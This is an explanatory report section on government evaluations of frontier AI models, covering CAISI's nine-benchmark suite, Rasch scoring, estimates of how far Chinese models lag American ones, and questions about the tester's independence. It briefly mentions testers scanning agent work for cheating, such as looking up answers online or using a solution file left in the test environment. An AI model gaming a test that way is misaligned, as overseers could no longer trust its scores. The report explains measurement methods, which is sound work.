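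Changes in the rate of improvement are easier to compare between versions of the index than scores are, because a ratio of two rates doesn't depend on the unit. In Epoch AI's data, the rate rose from 6 to 14 points a year, a factor of about 2.3. If Anthropic's version showed its models improving 2.3 times as fast after some date as before it, the two ratios could at least be compared. Both would still depend on the assumed curve and on how the mix of tests had changed. Outsiders can't check how much these factors affect Anthropic's version without the scores on its private tests.

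## A government test suite applied to rival developers' models

A government can avoid the conflict of interest in a developer's private index by testing every company's models itself. In the United States this is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. (By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but the evaluations described here came out under the old name.) Developers work with CAISI voluntarily. It has published only a handful of its evaluations, though *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that it had completed more than 40 by May, some of them on unreleased models.

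The most detailed public comparison concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. CAISI (2026) tested it in April alongside American models and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months.

### Nine tests under one set of rules

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. Earlier sections described ARC-AGI-2, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 hacking challenges. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model must rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. FrontierScience, from OpenAI, contains olympiad and research problems. The other three benchmarks use problems from school maths competitions.

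| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 79% | 63% | 46% |
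| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All five | CAISI's capability estimate | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI committed to the suite in advance, so it couldn't drop a test after seeing the results. This prevents the selective reporting that can make a release table misleading even when its scores are accurate. The chosen tests could still happen to suit some models better than others, and outsiders could verify the commitment only if CAISI had published the list beforehand.

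On the tests that required a harness, all the models used the same simple one and had the same budget. CAISI counts the budget in weighted tokens. Output tokens count in full, new input tokens count for 23%, and total input counts for another 2% to cover the history that an agent resends at every step. An agent that wrote 300,000 tokens, read a million new ones and sent 20 million in total would use 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens, just under the limit of one million on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. The limit on SWE-bench Verified was 500,000.

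CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. This avoids errors that outside hosts can introduce, but a tester can make the same errors on its own servers. CAISI therefore checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond.

### What a gap of 460 points means

To combine the results, CAISI uses the Rasch model, the version of item response theory in which every item has the same slope. Each question or task is an item here, not a whole benchmark as in the ECI. Success depends only on the difference between the model's capability and the item's difficulty:

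chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(capability − difficulty)))

The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are therefore exp(capability − difficulty). When two models attempt the same item, the difficulty cancels in the ratio of their odds, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every item.

CAISI then scales the scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving an item by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it has 10^(460/400), or about 14, times the odds of solving any given item. If the two margins of error are independent, the lead is between about 420 and 500 points, which multiplies the odds by between 11 and 18.

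| DeepSeek's chance on an item | GPT-5.5's chance on the same item |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The ratio is much smaller on eight of the nine benchmarks. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5's score of 71% corresponds to odds of 2.4 and DeepSeek's 32% to odds of 0.47, a ratio of about five. On SWE-bench Verified the ratio is 1.5. On the ninth benchmark, OTIS-AIME 2025, GPT-5.5's perfect score makes its odds infinite.

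One reason is that a benchmark mixes easy and hard items. Suppose GPT-5.5's odds of success are 14 times DeepSeek's on every item. If DeepSeek has a 90% chance on half the items and a 10% chance on the rest, it scores 50%. GPT-5.5 then has a 99% chance on the first half and 61% on the second, and scores 80%. The odds calculated from these total scores differ by a factor of only four. If DeepSeek's chances were 99% and 1%, GPT-5.5 would score 56%, and that factor would fall to 1.3. Items that are very easy or very hard for both models add little to the gap in percentages.

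The mix of items probably doesn't explain everything. On FrontierScience the scores are 79% and 74%, an odds ratio of 1.3, and a fourteenfold advantage would shrink that much only if very few items were of middling difficulty. More likely, GPT-5.5's lead is smaller in science than in hacking. If so, the figure of 14 is a kind of average of unequal leads, which the formula treats as a single lead.

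### Eight months behind, or two

CAISI expressed the score as a time lag by finding an older American model at the same level. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Both estimates are for the same model in the same month, so the difference comes mainly from which tests the two organisations chose and how they ran them.

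Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, traced the gap on CAISI's scale to three tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. A rough calculation supports this. CAISI gives each domain the same weight and divides it equally among the domain's tests. With these weights, GPT-5.5 averages 83% across the nine tests and DeepSeek averages 63%. CTF-Archive-Diamond contributes 7.8 points of that 20-point gap, ARC-AGI-2 6.6 and PortBench 3.4. The other six tests together account for about 2.

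ARC-AGI-2 counts for so much because it is the only test in its domain. It has a fifth of the weight, three times as much as any of the maths tests. CTF-Archive-Diamond has the same weight for the same reason. (CAISI's actual fit also included older benchmarks and models, so these shares are approximate.)

Without the three tests, DeepSeek would average 84.1% and Opus 4.6 would average 84.7%. The remaining two thirds of CAISI's suite therefore supports DeepSeek's claim that its model was about level with an American one released two months earlier, and the eight-month estimate depends on the three tests left out.

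CAISI points out that two of the three tests, PortBench and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, were held out from developers. If DeepSeek had trained heavily for public tests, it should do worse on hidden ones. The software results seem to fit this, since DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and by 34 on PortBench. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored 73% and 41% on the same two tests, almost exactly the same as DeepSeek, so PortBench may just be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. Secrecy also can't explain DeepSeek's low score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

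DeepSeek's score on that test is also less certain than the others, because CAISI ran only part of the benchmark and used its statistical model to estimate the rest. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI averaged scores differently from ARC Prize's official leaderboard and gave Opus 4.6 a score of 63%, compared with the official 68.8%. This shouldn't favour either country's models, because CAISI used the same method for all of them, but readers can't compare its figures directly with ARC Prize's.

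Brand and Lambert object mainly to the harness. Developers train their models to work in software such as Claude Code, so the models may perform below their ability in a simple loop with a fixed budget. Brand and Lambert would prefer to run each model in the harness that suits it, with its own prompts. That might narrow the gap, or widen it if American developers' harnesses help their models more. The two writers disagree about how close the best open models are to the closed ones.

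### How the suite changed by July

In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI applied a revised suite to another Chinese open-weight model, released on June 16. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in cybersecurity to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. These matches imply a lag of six months overall and four months in cybersecurity.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have scores on eight of the same tests, and on seven of those they are within about 2 points of each other. The only clear difference is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% and CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek was 32%. Despite these similar results, the two models matched American models released four months apart, so Chinese developers may not have gained the two months since April that the comparison suggests.

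The change in the suite probably explains part of this. The July results no longer included ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points. They added ExploitBench, in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Only four of the eight tests CAISI used to evaluate Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 were still in the suite by July. CAISI keeps older benchmarks in its statistical fit to link old and new models, but as with the ECI, a change of tests may still affect some models more than others.

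For the maths tests in the July report, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The prompt asks the model for an explanation, an exact final answer and a percentage for how confident it is, in that order. Since these instructions mostly concern layout, some of the gain may come from answers that were easier to grade.

CAISI seems to have used the prompt only for GLM-5.2, because the maths scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are the same as in May. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME and 97.8% on SMT, ahead of DeepSeek on both. If its scores had been 5% lower, it would have ranked last among the five models on all three maths tests. Rivals that did not get a tailored prompt may therefore have been at a disadvantage.

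### Four months, seven months and other lags

Epoch AI used the ECI to estimate that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones from January 1 to May 28, 2026. Using the same index, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

| Lag | Models compared | Tests | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Chosen by DeepSeek | April 2026 |
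| About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | CAISI's May suite | April 2026 |
| About 6 months | GLM-5.2 and American models | CAISI's July suite | June 2026 |
| 4 months on average | Best open and best closed models | Epoch AI's index | January to May 2026 |
| 7 months on average | Best Chinese and best American models | Epoch AI's index | 2023 to about the end of 2025 |

The last two rows compare largely the same models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. The rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another explains more of the difference. For the four-month figure, Epoch AI refitted the index many times to random resamples of its data, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the fits. A model that is probably behind can therefore count as level, especially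 if its estimate is imprecise because few benchmark scores are available. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, shows the effect. Its ECI of 151.6 was above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro scored when Google released it on November 18, 2025. By those values, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. But its uncertainty interval extended to 159.3, so the lenient rule could treat it as matching a model newer than GPT-5.

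The gap in scores, which averaged 8 points, also suggests a lag longer than four months. Frontier scores have recently risen by 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes about seven months.

When comparing countries, Epoch AI treated models within one ECI point as equal, which is closer to the stricter rule. The longer period also raised the average. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. That was the widest gap in the data, and the narrowest was four months.

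Epoch AI thinks its figure for open models may be too low for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. The first reason fits CAISI's finding that DeepSeek looked weaker on hidden tests. An eight-month lag for one model is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's averages, while a two-month lag would be shorter than any gap Epoch AI had recorded between the countries.

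### A tester with an interest in the result

CAISI works for a government that wants American companies to win. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced through NIST that "American AI dominates". The centre's current mission, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes evaluating "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards.

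CAISI's interest in the result isn't evidence that its scores are false, and several of its findings were unwelcome for American companies. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests. CAISI also compared DeepSeek's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model similar in both capability and price. On tasks both models solved, DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

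Anyone with enough money can rerun the public tests to check the scores. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, made a simpler check by comparing the 2025 report's scores with DeepSeek's own. The scores were close on three question-and-answer tests, but on SWE-bench Verified they were far from the generally accepted results. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on that test tend to be lower than other testers' and suggests its prompt, harness and token budget as likely reasons.

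CAISI's own checks have the same limit. It reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond and Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. But neither benchmark uses the agent harness, while two of the three benchmarks behind the eight-month estimate use it. PortBench is even harder for outsiders to check because they can't see its tasks. CAISI could let an independent group inspect them under a confidentiality agreement, which would keep most of the benefit of secrecy.

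The two countries' models also differ in their safeguards. For the capability tests in July, CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview without the system-level safeguards, the filters added to the public product. It left in place any refusals that developers had trained into the models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro without added filters, as someone who downloaded them would.

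The American models tested therefore had an advantage over the versions on sale, though not necessarily over the Chinese models. With the filters on, a refusal would have counted as a failure, as it did in one of the outside scores for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond. Removing the filters suits a government assessing national capabilities, but not a customer choosing between products.

Control over publication may be a bigger problem than the scoring. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. Two evaluations of Chinese models still came out in July. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that officials had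 asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

CAISI's advance commitment prevents it from choosing tests by their results, but the government can still choose which evaluations to release. If it published only those in which American models led, the public record would be biased even if every score were correct. NIST's list of AI news includes no model evaluation after July, so the public has no CAISI scores for the flagship models released in autumn.

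### What two governments tested together

The last of those July evaluations, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was a joint one by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI. It came out a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and covered only cybersecurity. The two institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

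On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the designers deliberately left a way through.

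| Model | Average steps completed | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Best American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 out of 10 for the top two |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 out of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not reported |

Each model had ten attempts, so the average number of steps is a steadier measure than the number of full solutions. Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models on both measures, and ahead of GLM-5.2 on average steps. Those American models again ran without their system-level safeguards.

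UK AISI and CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on CAISI's cybersecurity scale, but with a wider margin of error than for other models because the estimate came from ExploitBench alone. The margin accounts only for chance, so it doesn't cover the error that would arise if Kimi K3 were unusually good or bad at attacking browsers compared with other hacking. More attempts on the same flaws wouldn't reveal that error.

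Joint testing didn't remove small discrepancies between reports either. In CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. In the joint report it scored 24%, nearly three standard errors higher, so the settings may have changed. The difference is small next to the 8-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but it would matter for models with closer scores.

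### Shared methods without a shared test

Governments have agreed more on how to run benchmarks than on which ones to run. In early 2026 CAISI asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in its own guide for outside testers.

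The Network's advice covers several of the problems in CAISI's reports. The Network advises testers to record whether safeguards were on, which company hosted the model, and which settings they tried and rejected. It also recommends that they compare early results with the developer's published scores, investigate large differences, and read or scan the models' work for cheating, such as looking up answers online or finding a solution file left in the test environment.

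One recommendation would make many scores less precise. A tester who tries several prompts and reports the best score may have found one that just happens to suit those questions. The Network therefore advises testers to explore with a few items, use 70 to 80% of the items to tune the prompts, and keep the other 20 to 30% for the final score. On GPQA Diamond, that would leave 40 to 59 questions, and the 95% margin of error on a score of 80% would grow from about 6 points to between 10 and 12. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and testers could use a smaller share for tuning on a large benchmark.

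The guide doesn't try to cover everything specific to agents, such as harness design, although many of its practices apply to them. CAISI's results differ most from other testers' on agent tests, and a common method would help most there.

NIST is also building tests that will give volunteers the same data, measures and scoring, according to its road map (NIST, 2026). The tests are part of its AI Technology Evaluation, the programme that keeps test data out of developers' reach. But NIST is starting with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the results will provide little evidence of general capability.

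The first benchmark from CAISSI's partnership with Scale AI is equally specialised. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have both useful and harmful applications. Scale kept the questions private and tested about 30 frontier models. They averaged roughly 50%, and the best scored about 67%.

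In August, NIST also published a draft framework that helps organisations build their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests (ANSI, 2026). A hospital and a bank that both followed it would learn more about which model suits them, but nobody could compare their scores directly because their tests would differ.
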